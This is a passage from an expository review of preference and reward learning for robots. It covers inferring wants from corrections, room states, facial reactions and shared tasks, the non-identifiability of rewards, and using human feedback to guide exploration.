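Here ξ is the planned path, Δq is the displacement, and A⁻¹ is a matrix that spreads the displacement smoothly over neighbouring points while the start and end stay fixed. The robot then applies the same Boltzmann formula as before. Since every option ends in the same place, the robot cannot learn from a push how much the person wants the arm to get there.

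The conclusion again depends on the set of options. Suppose someone pushes the arm 10 centimetres further from a laptop and lets go. If the options include 5 and 20 centimetres, the push suggests that 10 is about right. Jeon and colleagues also describe a simpler method that compares only the original path with the improved one. A robot using that method would learn that the new path is better, but not that 10 centimetres is far enough.

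A push also changes several things at once. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, point out that dragging an arm away from a laptop also moves it relative to the table's edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture. Any of these changes could be what the person wanted. They instead replay the robot's motion while the person rearranges the objects until the motion is acceptable. Because the motion stays the same, only the moved objects can explain the edit.

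They tested this with a laptop that the arm should avoid and a cup beside it that didn't matter. None of the four models learned that the laptop was the thing to avoid when the examples consisted of moving the arm. When the examples consisted of moving the laptop, one model learned roughly the right area to avoid, two learned areas that were too wide, and the fourth, an older method included for comparison, failed. The successful model relied on hand-designed measurements of distance and direction. The researchers also made all the examples themselves and have not yet tested the method with users, who may be less careful to move only what matters. Rearranging a scene to teach a robot is explicit feedback, but people also move laptops out of a robot's way without meaning to teach it, and a robot that keeps to the same path could learn from this that it should avoid the laptop.

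### What the state of a room reveals

People also leave evidence of what they want in the places where they live and work. If the delivery robot finds a track worn into the grass around the wet ground, it can infer that people go to some trouble to avoid the wet ground, even though it has never seen anyone walk there. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a household robot that has to cross a room with a vase in the middle. The robot's instructions mention only the door on the other side. But someone has been living around the vase and it is still intact, so that person probably cares about keeping it that way.

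To formalise this, they imagine a person, Alice, who acted in the room for some time before the robot arrived. For each utility function r that she might have, they ask how probable it is that she would have left the room in its present state s₀:

P(s₀ | r) = Σ P(past | r), summed over every past that ends in s₀

A past is a sequence of states and actions. The algorithm calculates its probability by assuming that Alice made a Boltzmann-rational choice at each step. It starts with a guess at how much she values each feature of the room, such as the number of broken vases, then simulates possible pasts and adjusts the guess to make s₀ more probable. Jeon and colleagues fit this into their framework by treating Alice as having chosen s₀ from all the states she could have left behind, which gives a slightly different formula.

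An intact vase is stronger evidence that Alice is careful the longer she has been there. Suppose a careless person would break it on one crossing in five and a careful person never would. One crossing that leaves the vase intact raises the probability that Alice is careful from 0.5 to only 0.56, while ten raise it to 0.90.

In small grid worlds, Shah and colleagues compared the method with two simpler ways of preventing damage. One penalises any change to the features of the room, and the other penalises actions that make other states harder to reach, such as breaking something that nobody can mend. The table shows whether the robot did what Alice wanted.

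| Situation | Penalise any change | Penalise lost possibilities | Infer wants from the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vase stands on the direct route | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A toy train is moving around the room | No | Yes | Yes |
| There are apples in a basket near some trees | No | No | Yes |
| A toy train needs a new battery | No | No | Yes |
| A vase stands where Alice never had reason to walk | Yes | Yes | No |

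The robot that penalised any change broke the train to stop it from moving. In the apple world, a robot with no instructions inferred from two apples in the basket that Alice wanted more, and started picking them. In the battery world, it saw a running train and one battery fewer than before, so it replaced the train's battery when needed. It also concluded that Alice disliked batteries, because wanting fewer batteries and wanting a running train explain the state of the room almost equally well.

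The last row shows a serious limitation. When Alice never went near the vase, it stayed intact whether or not she cared about it, so the robot learned nothing about her preference and broke the vase. The robot avoided the vase when the researchers stopped telling it where Alice had started. It then had to consider pasts in which she walked past the vase, so the intact vase was again evidence that she cared about it. This fixed the behaviour in this room only because the robot didn't know her starting position, which would have made that evidence worthless.

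The robot also has to assume how long Alice has been acting. If it overestimates this, it still learns what to avoid, but it may infer that someone who picked only two apples in a hundred steps doesn't care much about apples. Shah and colleagues gave their robots an exact model of each world and a list of features that might matter. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced much of this with neural networks that learn useful features and simulate actions backwards in time. Its algorithm could reproduce a skill in a physics simulator from a single snapshot. But the snapshots came from a policy that performed the skill optimally, while a real kitchen reflects the habits of several people who may disagree about where things go.

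Even a correct inference may not determine what the robot should do. Alice's inferred wants usually favour keeping the room as it is, while her instructions usually require some change. Shah and colleagues add the two with an adjustable weight, but suggest that a robot might do better to tell her about the conflict and ask what to do. They also doubt whether a robot should perform tasks it has only inferred, since it might pick apples when she has asked for something else.

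### Combining several signals

A robot may get more than one kind of evidence about the same person. Jeon and colleagues combine them by multiplying their probabilities:

P(r | c₁, …, cₙ) ∝ P(r) · P(c₁ | r) · … · P(cₙ | r)

The symbol ∝ means the beliefs must still be scaled to add up to 1. Each signal c has its own options, its own mapping to outcomes and its own β, so the robot can give less weight to a clumsy push than to a deliberate comparison. Suppose the person who switched off the delivery robot also frowned at it, and people who mind wet ground are twice as likely to frown at such a moment as people who don't. The switch-off made A 3.3 times as likely as B, and the frown doubles this to about 6.6, which raises belief in A from 0.77 to 0.87.

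This calculation assumes that the signals are independent once the utility function is known. If a bad phone call made the person both frown and reach for the switch, the robot would count one misleading cause twice.

Independence also fails when the person can choose which kind of feedback to give. Suppose the robot knows that the person wants it to stop crossing the wet ground, but not why. Under A, they mind the wet ground, and the dry path would be worth +1. Under another utility function, C, they don't want a robot at the gate at all, perhaps because a baby is asleep, and the dry path is worth −2. The robot's current plan is worth −2 under both. If the robot compares switching off only with doing nothing, the switch-off is equally likely under A and C, so it doesn't help the robot distinguish them. But if the person was choosing between switching the robot off and pushing it towards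 the dry path, and both were equally easy, they would switch it off with probability 0.27 under A and 0.88 under C (with β = 1). Seeing the switch-off then raises the robot's belief in C from 0.5 to 0.77.

Jeon and colleagues call this choice between kinds of feedback a meta-choice and give it a separate reliability, β₀. They simulated people who could switch off or correct a robot on its way to a goal near lava. When every possible correction led through the lava, being switched off made the robot more confident that lava was bad. When the person corrected the robot instead of switching it off, the robot learned that reaching the goal was important. Robots that accounted for the meta-choice made better decisions in new environments.

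They also tested what happens when the robot is wrong about β₀. If the simulated person chose between kinds of feedback at random, a robot that assumed otherwise formed badly distorted beliefs. If the person chose with at least moderate care, misjudging how much care did little harm. A frightened person may hit the nearest button, so a robot should probably ignore the meta-choice unless it has evidence that the person makes such choices deliberately.

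### Inferring rewards from faces, live

In the second stage of EMPATHIC, Cui and colleagues applied Bayes' rule to facial expressions. They already had a network that estimated from a face whether the bus in *Robotaxi* had just earned +6, −1 or −5, so they didn't need a formula for how people choose. The bus now had to find out which reward belonged to passengers, roadblocks and parked cars. There are six ways to assign three rewards to three objects, and the system kept a probability for each:

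P(m | q, x) ∝ P(q | x, m) · P(m)

Here m is one of the six rankings, q is the event and x is the person's reaction. Suppose the bus hits a parked car, and from the observer's face the network assigns a probability of 0.5 to −5, 0.3 to −1 and 0.2 to +6. The system multiplies the probability of each ranking by the number for the value it gives parked cars, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If all six rankings started equal, the two that value parked cars at −5 rise to 0.25 each, the two at −1 fall to 0.15 each, and the two at +6 fall to 0.10 each. The bus then plans a route that is approximately the best one for the likeliest ranking. That ranking and the route may change after more events and reactions.

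Ten new observers each watched one session. In nine of the ten, the bus earned more than it would have under a random policy. In seven, the system ended up assigning the most probability to rankings that lead to optimal behaviour. It reached high confidence in a ranking that put passengers first in only three sessions. Two of the six possible rankings put passengers first, so a random guess would pick one of them about a third of the time.

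The result is encouraging because the network had never seen these faces and the bus was learning from live reactions. But the test had only ten sessions, and Cui and colleagues had to run it informally during the COVID-19 pandemic. The observers were unpaid friends watching at home, so they had less reason to care how the bus did, and they didn't get to practise driving it first. The researchers suspect this made the results worse.

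They also used their earlier recordings to check how much the starting beliefs mattered. In four of six cases, the system recovered the correct ranking after enough events. The hardest starting point to recover from was a 90% belief in a ranking that swapped roadblocks and parked cars. That makes sense, because observers had reacted so similarly to the two kinds of crash that their reactions gave little evidence of which should rank higher.

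### Learning preferences while sharing a task

Most of these methods assume that the person is watching or interrupting a robot. Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, studied people who had their own work to do. A robot arm passed ingredients to a person assembling a pizza. Both knew the recipe, but the robot didn't know the order in which the person wanted the toppings or how many containers they would accept on the work surface at once. The person could press a button to approve or disapprove of the robot's actions. The robot could also learn from how the person made the pizza, which is implicit feedback.

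The researchers describe the person's reward for an action a in state s as

R(s, a) = R_goal(s, a) + γ · w · φ(s, a)

R_goal rewards progress on the pizza. φ lists features that might matter, such as whether cheese goes on before sauce. w contains the weight the person gives to each feature, and γ sets how much preferences count relative to the goal. The robot's reward has the same form and uses the same w, so if someone puts cheese on first, the robot infers that it should also bring the cheese first. Sharing w lets the robot learn from actions that aren't about it, but would mislead the delivery robot, because that robot doesn't need to keep shoes dry.

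The robot treats each of the person's actions as a Boltzmann-rational choice over the other available actions. It interprets an approving button press as a preference for the robot's action over its alternatives, and a disapproving press as a preference for the alternatives. It then looks for the weights that make all these choices jointly most probable.

In 100 simulated collaborations of ten pizzas each, the average error in the weights was 0.15 when the robot used both kinds of feedback, 0.25 with buttons alone and 0.24 with actions alone. Error generally rose when the robot assumed the wrong β for the person's actions. But the simulated people chose their actions by the same formula the robot used to interpret them, which is the best case for any method of this kind.

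With 21 real people, who made three pizzas each, the advantage was much less clear:

| Feedback used | Error in the weights | Robot actions that would conflict with the person's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Buttons only | 1.005 | 47% |
| The person's actions only | 0.911 | 33% |
| Both | 0.849 | 36% |

The overall difference in error was not significant (p = 0.07), and on the measure that matters more to a cook, adding the buttons to the actions didn't help. The robot learned from the recordings afterwards, so no participant experienced a robot adapting to them. Participants had picked their preferences from a list and gone through examples with the experimenter, which probably made their behaviour more consistent than it would be in their own kitchens. Still, the study suggests that people's ordinary work contains at least as much information as their occasional button presses, and the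 robot gets it without interrupting them.

### Inferring a goal in time to help

An assistant often needs to infer a person's current goal, which is narrower than what they want in general. If someone takes two plates from a cupboard, a helper that guesses they are setting the table can fetch the forks. It has to guess early enough to be useful, but if it guesses wrong, it will fetch the wrong things. Bayes' rule applies here too, but a person at home could have a vast number of goals, and it is too slow to work out, after every action, how they would pursue each one.

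Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, trained small language models, some of which also take images, to do this quickly. After each action, the model proposes several goals and gives each a probability. Nobody tells it the person's real goal during training. Instead, it earns a reward for proposing goals that explain what the person did:

Reward = Σ qᵢ · log[P(actions | mᵢ) · P(mᵢ)] − Σ qᵢ · log qᵢ

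Here mᵢ is a proposed goal and qᵢ is the probability the model gives it. P(actions | mᵢ) is the probability that someone with that goal would act as the person did, as estimated by a planning program or another language model. P(mᵢ) is how plausible the goal was before the actions were observed, which discourages unlikely goals such as putting an apple in the dishwasher. The second sum is larger when the model spreads its probability over several goals. For any fixed set of proposed goals, the reward is highest when each qᵢ matches the probability from Bayes' rule, so training teaches the model to approximate the full calculation in a single step.

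In a simulated household, a helper using a four-billion-parameter model let a simulated person finish 2.3% faster before the model was trained and 19.1% faster afterward. The speedup was 17.7% with Gemini-3-Flash and 9.4% with GPT-5.2, both commercial models. In a simpler grid world, neither commercial model produced a speedup, because their guesses changed so often that the helper kept changing direction.

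The household model produced a larger speedup when it considered several possible goals. When Zhang and colleagues made it propose only one, the speedup fell from 19.1% to 10.3%. It fell to 5.2% when they removed the part of the reward that encourages the model to spread its probability across goals, because the model then became too sure of one goal too early.

Twelve people also carried out four household tasks in the simulator with different helpers. The trained model made them 19.7% faster, and its untrained version made them 2.6% faster. Gemini-3-Flash made them 23.4% faster, but the difference from the trained model was not statistically significant. These are some of the strongest results with real people in this area, although they measure only how fast people finished. A person who is glad to have the forks on the table sooner and one who would have preferred to set it themselves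 would take much the same actions leading up to the second plate.

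## Why can the same behaviour fit many utility functions?

In the examples so far, the robot chose between a few utility functions a designer had listed in advance. If it considers every possible utility function, many of them explain the same behaviour equally well, and some of these imply opposite actions. One reason is that the same behaviour can be best under different rewards. Another is that people's actions depend on their competence as well as what they want, and the robot observes neither. The robot may also be wrong about what options a person had, how reliably they choose, or what they believe. More data solves only some of these problems.

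### Different rewards, same best behaviour

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out the full set of reward functions that make a given policy optimal. The set always includes a reward of zero for everything, because every policy is then equally good and therefore optimal.

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the best behaviour either. This ambiguity remains when people make mistakes, because the Boltzmann formula contains only the product of β and the reward. Someone who values a plan at −2 and chooses with β = 1 behaves like someone who values it at −10 and chooses with β = 0.2. A robot that has to weigh one person's dislike against another's therefore needs to know how reliably each chooses.

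Another family of changes moves reward from one moment to another. Choose any function Φ that gives a number, called a potential, to each state, and replace R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state before the action, s′ is the state after it, and γ is the discount. Along a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T, the added terms sum to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

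Each potential in between is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last remain. If the potential is zero wherever the task ends, every path's total changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the best path stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that this works for any potential. They also proved that, without more knowledge of the task, no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to preserve the best policy.

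The person at the window counts each step as −1 and crossing the wet ground as −10. If the wet ground has a potential of −10 and everywhere else has a potential of 0, with no discounting, then under R′ taking the turning towards the wet ground earns an extra −10, and crossing it earns −10 + 0 − (−10) = 0. The person dislikes wet ground under R, but under R′ they dislike that turning and don't mind getting wet.

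| | Under R | Under R′ |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the turning | 0 | −10 |
| Crossing the wet ground | −10 | 0 |
| Whole wet path, with its 8 steps | −18 | −18 |
| Whole dry path, with its 12 steps | −12 | −12 |
| Shorter path after someone lays boards over the wet ground | −8 | −18 |

Both people take the dry path every day, so we can't tell R from R′ by watching them. The difference matters once there are boards over the wet ground. The terms cancelled only because the turning led to the wet ground, and now it leads onto the boards. A robot that has stored R′ as a list of rewards for each action in each place will keep going the long way round to avoid a harmless turning.

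### The same problem in economics

Economists began inferring what people want from sequences of choices in the 1980s, more than a decade before computer scientists started work on inverse reinforcement learning. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares the two fields. Economists usually aim to predict how people would respond to an untried policy. For example, Gillingham and colleagues estimated what Danish drivers want from their cars under a very high tax on new ones, then used the estimates to predict what would happen if the tax fell.

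Economists and computer scientists arrived at the same exponential formula for choices but explain it differently. Economists usually assume that people choose the best option for reasons the researcher only partly sees, so someone who takes the wet path one day may be wearing boots. Some computer scientists treat the same choice as a mistake.

The formula also shows how much information is missing. Choices reveal only differences between action values:

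β[Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)] = ln[P(a | s) / P(b | s)]

If someone takes the dry path nine times out of ten and β = 1, that path's action value is higher than the other path's by ln 9, or about 2.2. We can't tell from their choices whether both values are high or both are low. This leaves one number undetermined for every state, which is the same freedom that lets us choose any potential Φ. A researcher can get a perfect fit by rewarding each action with the logarithm of how often the person takes it, but that reward only restates what the person does.

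Economists often supply the missing information by assuming they know the reward for one action in every state. Lee, Sudhir and Wang, who studied readers of serial fiction, assumed that giving up on a story is worth zero. Rawat and Rust warn that if such an assumption is wrong, the model can fit past behaviour perfectly but predict the wrong behaviour in new conditions.

Another solution is to watch people in more than one environment. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved that two environments are enough to identify the reward up to a constant, if the consequences of actions differ sufficiently between the two. In the example, a robot could watch what the person does after someone lays the boards. But a household robot can't usually arrange such an experiment, and the proof assumes that the person chooses according to the formula in both environments.

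Fu, Luo and Levine instead tried to separate the reward from the potential during training by giving each its own neural network. They tested this on a simulated four-legged robot after disabling two of its legs. With a reward learned this way, the robot developed a crawling gait, while a robot trained by an earlier imitation method failed completely. Their proof that the method recovers the true reward applies only when actions have predictable results and the reward depends on the state alone, so it wouldn't cover a person who cares how the robot does something as well as where it ends up.

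These ambiguities do little harm while the environment stays the same. Barnes and colleagues inferred route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, and their recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16% to 24%. Rawat and Rust believe this is the largest published use of inverse reinforcement learning. The method can succeed even if the inferred reward differs from travellers' own, as long as it leads to the same routes on the same roads.

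### Separating what people want from how well they pursue it

Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) describes a harder problem. It models a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, mistakes and biases. The robot observes only the behaviour, p(R). The paper assumes the robot can already predict what the person would do in every situation, to show that the problem isn't a lack of data.

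Take someone who always walks round the wet ground. Their behaviour fits each of these explanations:

- They dislike wet ground and are good at getting what they want.
- They love wet ground and always do the opposite of what would get it.
- They want nothing and walk that way out of habit.

The competent person has planner p and reward R. The perverse person has planner −p and reward −R, where −p gives the same behaviour for any reward as p gives for its negative. The two people behave identically because (−p)(−R) = p(R). The habitual person's planner produces the same behaviour whatever the reward, so their reward could be anything, including zero. Every possible reward function fits the behaviour when paired with some planner.

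A helpful robot should avoid the wet ground for the competent person and seek it out for the perverse one. Laying boards wouldn't reveal which person it is helping, because both would change their route in the same way. If the robot assumes nothing about planners, whatever it does, its loss under some compatible reward function will be at least half the worst possible loss.

Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when several fit, doesn't help much here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Turning the competent person into the perverse one takes only a couple of minus signs, so the two explanations are about equally simple. The habit explanation is also short. A program can run the shortest explanation of the behaviour, whatever that is, to obtain the behaviour, then add that the person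 does this and wants nothing. This program is only slightly longer than the shortest explanation.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that any explanation most people would accept is much longer, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. In an experiment by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. This is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences a judgement. A full account of what these people want would have to state how much of each price was due to anchoring, and the prices alone don't show this.

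This last argument is a conjecture, and there is reason to doubt it. The shortest available explanation can still be very long. If brains contain something like wants and something like planning, the shortest program that reproduces human behaviour may have to include both. The habit explanation would then be longer than the reasonable one, but only slightly, so a preference for simplicity would still do little to distinguish the competent person from the perverse one.

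*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this situation with rival theories in physics that make identical predictions. No data could change the theories' relative probability, but anyone who only wants predictions can use either one. A robot acting for someone can't treat the two explanations of that person's behaviour as interchangeable, because they would lead it to take different paths.

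### What outside assumptions can add

People judge what others want all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, their term for assumptions that aren't learned from observing behaviour. One such assumption in the Boltzmann formula is that β is positive, which rules out the perverse person, whose β would be negative. Cui and colleagues used a different kind of outside information. They paid people according to the bus's score, which gave them grounds for assuming what those people wanted.

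It is unclear how many such assumptions a system would need. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic case in which a few labelled examples are enough. Once the system is told that anchoring is a bias and that people are at least weakly rational, it can make sense of psychology papers, novels and encyclopedias, which contain far more information about what people want. Without those examples, the system can only treat the same texts as more human behaviour to predict.

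In the pessimistic case, preferences and biases overlap too much for a system to learn the difference from a few examples. Armstrong points out that anchoring resembles a taste more than it resembles racial bias or hindsight bias, and that moral feelings about purity reuse part of the emotion of disgust. A system might learn to sort the examples correctly but fail on cases unlike them. Greater intelligence wouldn't solve this, because the categories would be poorly defined.

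Replying to Armstrong, Sammy Martin suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. For example, people tend to be more impatient in their actions than in their stated preferences, so a difference between the two could point to a bias. This is a good reason to collect some explicit feedback even when implicit feedback is plentiful. The comparison doesn't help with biases that affect actions and approval equally, and it doesn't show which of the two to trust when they differ.

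Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, suggest giving weight to people's preferences about their own preferences. For instance, a system could take into account that someone would rather not have the prejudices they have. But they note that people resolve conflicts between their preferences inconsistently, depending on their circumstances and how the issue is framed.

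### When the model of the person is wrong

Most practical systems avoid the extreme explanations by assuming a particular model of how people choose. If the model is wrong, they can confidently infer the wrong utility. Suppose a robot watches someone walk from the fork to the gate on 20 days, and they take the dry path on 18 of them. The dry path is 4 steps longer. If w is the number of extra steps the person would walk to avoid the wet ground, the Boltzmann formula gives

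w = 4 + ln(18/2) / β

With β = 1, the robot infers that w is 6.2. The table shows how that estimate should change if one of the robot's assumptions is false.

| The robot assumes | In fact | Correct value of w |
|---|---|---|
| The person chooses with β = 1 | β is 0.5 | 8.4 |
| Both paths were open every day | A van blocked the wet path on 17 of the days when the person took the dry one | 3.3 |
| The person knows how long the paths are | They think the dry path is only 1 step longer | 3.2 |

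In the example with the van, the person had a real choice on only three days and took the wet path on two of them. In the example with the false belief, the person would take the shorter path if they knew how long the other one was. Both people would prefer the wet path to four extra steps, but the robot concludes the opposite. Watching for another 200 days under the same conditions would only make the robot more confident in this wrong conclusion.

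Misjudging β could lead the robot to the wrong conclusion at another fork, even though it doesn't at this one. If the dry path were seven steps longer, the robot would expect the person to prefer the wet path, but someone with a w of 8.4 would prefer the dry one.

The formula also treats mistakes as random, while many human mistakes follow a pattern. Suppose someone intends each morning to go round, but sees the gate ahead, cuts across and regrets it. If they do this on 18 days out of 20, the robot infers a w of 1.8 and concludes that they hardly mind wet ground. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman showing that repeated mistakes of this kind can mislead a system that treats all mistakes as random.

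Evans and colleagues addressed this by modelling specific biases, such as short-sighted planning, and inferring them together with the person's preferences. This can work when researchers know which biases to expect. But psychologists have described hundreds, and a system that includes too many of them can fit almost any behaviour with almost any reward. Other researchers have tried starting with a planner that is close to noisily rational and letting it adapt to a person's systematic mistakes. This is less restrictive but still starts from a normative assumption.

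Beliefs cause a similar difficulty. Economists often assume rational expectations, meaning that people's expectations match the true probabilities. Rawat and Rust point out that methods which learn directly from recorded actions and outcomes also make this assumption, even though they never represent anyone's beliefs. Someone who wrongly thinks a robot is about to tip over may switch it off, and such a method would infer that they dislike what the robot was going to do.

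Researchers can infer people's beliefs if they already know what those people want. Anderson, Rosen and colleagues assume that professional tennis players want to win, and argue that the players' poor choices about where to aim their serves come from mistaken beliefs about which serves work best. A household robot can seldom be so sure of someone's goal. In a poker example from Armstrong and Mindermann, both the player's goal and her beliefs are unknown. She has a strong hand and stays in against an opponent who is betting confidently. She may want the money and expect to win because her cards are strong, or she may want to flatter her opponent by letting him win and expect to lose because he seems confident. These goals are opposite, but staying in is sensible in either case, given what she believes.

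### People who are still learning

Someone new to a film service may try several genres before finding out that they like thrillers. Their early choices reflect what they don't yet know as well as what they want. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study whether an observer can infer such a person's reward function from their actions. The person receives rewards and improves over time, but the observer never sees the rewards.

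They consider two models of the person. A no-regret learner may make mistakes indefinitely, but their average loss, compared with always doing the best thing, shrinks towards zero. A Boltzmann learner chooses by the usual formula, using estimates of the rewards that become accurate over time. What the observer can learn depends on the model:

| What the observer tries to infer | No-regret learner | Boltzmann learner |
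|---|---|---|
| The best action | Guaranteed | Conjectured bound |
| The Boltzmann choice probabilities that the true rewards imply | Impossible | Conjectured bound |
| The value of each action | Impossible | Guaranteed |

"Guaranteed" means the observer's average error shrinks towards zero, and "impossible" means no method can ensure this for every such learner. Under the conjectured bounds, the total error would grow no faster than the square root of the number of observations.

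The guarantee for no-regret learners comes from predicting that the person's last action was the best one. The observer then repeats the person's mistakes one step late, so its total loss is at most slightly larger than the person's. If there are several states, the observer copies the person's last action in each state.

Copying a person's choices doesn't reveal how much they prefer one thing to another. Someone who slightly prefers thrillers to comedies and someone who loves thrillers and hates comedies may both end up watching only thrillers, and from then on their choices don't show the difference. A Boltzmann learner, however, still chooses worse options occasionally, and the worst ones least often. An observer can therefore look for the rewards that would produce the frequencies it has seen.

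This means that an observer can learn more from a person who keeps making mistakes of a known kind than from one who learns to choose perfectly. But the observer has to know β and fix the sum of the rewards in advance, because choices reveal only the differences between rewards. The guarantees also apply to the long run and assume that the person's true rewards stay the same, so neither model covers someone whose taste in films changes as they watch.

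### Keeping every reward that fits

Rather than choosing one reward function, a system can keep all those that are consistent with what it has seen. Researchers call this collection the feasible reward set. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, build it from several people who all make mistakes. Each person comes with a declared bound ε on how far their behaviour falls short of the best possible. The system keeps a reward function r only if, for every person,

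(best total possible under r) − (total the person achieves under r) ≤ ε

Suppose one person always takes the dry path, and we assume this is at most 1 step worse than their best choice. If w were less than 4, the wet path would be better for them by 4 − w steps, so w must be at least 3. Another person, who minds wet ground just as much, always takes the wet path, and we assume this is at most 2 steps worse than their best choice, so w can be at most 6. We can narrow the range of w this way without assuming that either person chooses the best path.

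Each additional person either shrinks the feasible set of rewards or leaves it unchanged. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues proved that a sufficiently varied group of people can narrow the set to rewards that make the best behaviour optimal or nearly optimal, even if nobody in the group behaves nearly optimally. Methods that look for the single most probable reward tend to overvalue whatever people do often. The paper describes cases in which two such methods keep a fixed error, while the possible error of the feasible set can be made as small as desired. The paper's method also did better than the alternatives in experiments with grid worlds and with fine-tuning a language model.

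Some rewards that fit the observed behaviour are still useless to a robot. A reward that is the same for every action in every state makes all behaviour optimal, so no observation can rule it out. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues therefore need additional rules to choose a reward that distinguishes good behaviour from bad.

The bounds are also normative assumptions, since behaviour alone doesn't show how far someone falls short of what they want. The system may discard the person's true reward if a bound is too small, and can rule out almost no candidate rewards if it is too large. People who frown at a robot or switch it off don't supply such a bound, so a designer would have to choose one.

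That choice can determine what the robot does. If w is between 3 and 6, the dry path is at most 1 step worse for the person than the best choice, while the wet path could be 2 steps worse, so a cautious robot would take the dry path. But if we allow that the first person might be losing as many as 3 steps, w could be as low as 1. The dry path could then be 3 steps worse than the best choice, and the same robot would cross the wet ground.

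## How can feedback guide exploration without becoming the goal?

A system can treat a person's reaction as a suggestion about what to try next, and let a separate task reward determine what it finally learns. It can then use the reaction without identifying which of many possible utility functions explains it.

Suggestions help most when the task reward is rare. Akinola and colleagues gave their simulated robot 100 points for reaching a goal and took away 100 for a collision and 1 for any other move. The best route needed at least 17 moves, with three actions to choose from each time. A robot moving at random would follow one particular 17-move route about once in 129 million attempts. With a guide that chose the right move 80% of the time, it would do so about once in 44. The real chances of success are higher, because other routes also reach the goal. Even a guide that fails 43 times out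 of 44 can help, because the robot only has to reach the goal occasionally to start learning from the points.

### Why mistaken feedback does less harm

The system can find out that a suggestion is wrong by following it. Suppose someone frowns at the delivery robot because they wrongly think the dry path is shorter. The robot makes only a few longer trips as a result, because it can compare the two paths once it has tried both. If it had added the frown to its reward instead, it might have preferred the dry path permanently.

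In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Feedback-based Exploration*, Scholten, Wout and colleagues (2019) gave learners corrections, some deliberately wrong, on three simulated control tasks. A learner that relied on corrections alone failed when more than 10% of them were wrong. Wrong corrections hardly slowed a learner that used corrections to choose what to try and judged the results by the task's own reward. In another test, the program giving the corrections could fly a lunar lander but not land it, and the learner worked out the landing for itself. Most corrections came from programs, but tests with three people had similar results.

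This protection disappears when there is no separate task reward. *SENIOR* (2025) uses people's comparisons both to learn a reward function and to guide exploration, so a wrong comparison can also change the robot's goal. On two robot tasks, making 10% of the comparisons wrong seriously reduced performance.

Guidance can also do lasting harm if it keeps the system from trying the right action. Suppose the delivery robot starts by assuming that each path is worth −20, and an observer steers it onto the dry path every day. It learns that the dry path is worth −12. After the observer leaves, it stays on the dry path because its estimate for the wet path is still −20, so it never discovers that the wet path is worth −8. To avoid this, the robot has to try the wet path sometimes, for example by choosing at random one day in ten.

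Starting with high estimates creates the opposite problem. If the robot assumes that both paths are worth 0, its estimate for the recommended path drops to −12 with experience, while the untried path stays at 0 and looks better. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, saw this happen when they compared eight ways of using human feedback. Nearly all eight worked better with low starting estimates, although a learner without feedback did better with high ones.

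When feedback only guides exploration, the task reward overrides people's real wishes as well as their mistakes. If the frown comes from someone who really minds wet ground, the delivery robot still goes back to the wet path, because its reward doesn't include their dislike. Using feedback this way therefore suits tasks where the designers have specified the right goal but the robot doesn't yet know how to reach it.

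### Four ways to combine feedback with a task reward

The most careful comparison of these methods comes from Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*. They started with TAMER, a system that learns to predict a trainer's approval or disapproval of each action. The prediction is Ĥ(s, a), where s is the state and a is the action. They then gave it to a standard reinforcement learner in four different ways:

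- Reward shaping adds the prediction to the task reward: R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + k · Ĥ(s, a).
- Q augmentation adds it to the action value, both when choosing actions and when updating the estimates: Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + k · Ĥ(s, a).
- Action biasing uses the same sum, Q(s, a) + k · Ĥ(s, a), but only when choosing actions.
- Control sharing takes the action with the highest Ĥ(s, a) with probability min(k, 1), and otherwise lets the learner choose as usual.

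Here k sets how much the feedback counts. (Knox and Stone call it β, but it has nothing to do with the β in the Boltzmann formula.)

The delivery robot shows how action biasing and reward shaping differ. Suppose it has learned that the wet path is worth −8 and the dry path −12, and it predicts feedback of −1 for the wet path and +1 for the dry one. With action biasing and k = 3, it compares −8 − 3 = −11 with −12 + 3 = −9 and takes the dry path. Its stored values are still −8 and −12, so it returns to the wet path as soon as k falls below 2. With reward shaping, the robot learns from the feedback as part of its experience, and the stored values move towards −11 and −9. When k falls, those values are out of date, and the robot has to travel both paths again to correct them.

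Knox and Stone tested the methods on two standard problems. In mountain car, a car too weak to drive straight up a hill has to rock back and forth to gain momentum, and it loses a point at every step until it reaches the top. In cart pole, a moving cart has to keep a pole upright and earns a point for every step the pole stays up. For mountain car, they used feedback from two trainers, one of middling skill and the other the best of 19. One of the authors trained the model for cart pole.

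Each method was compared with a learner that had no feedback and with a policy that simply followed the predicted feedback. To succeed fully, a method had to beat both on average reward over the whole run and on final performance.

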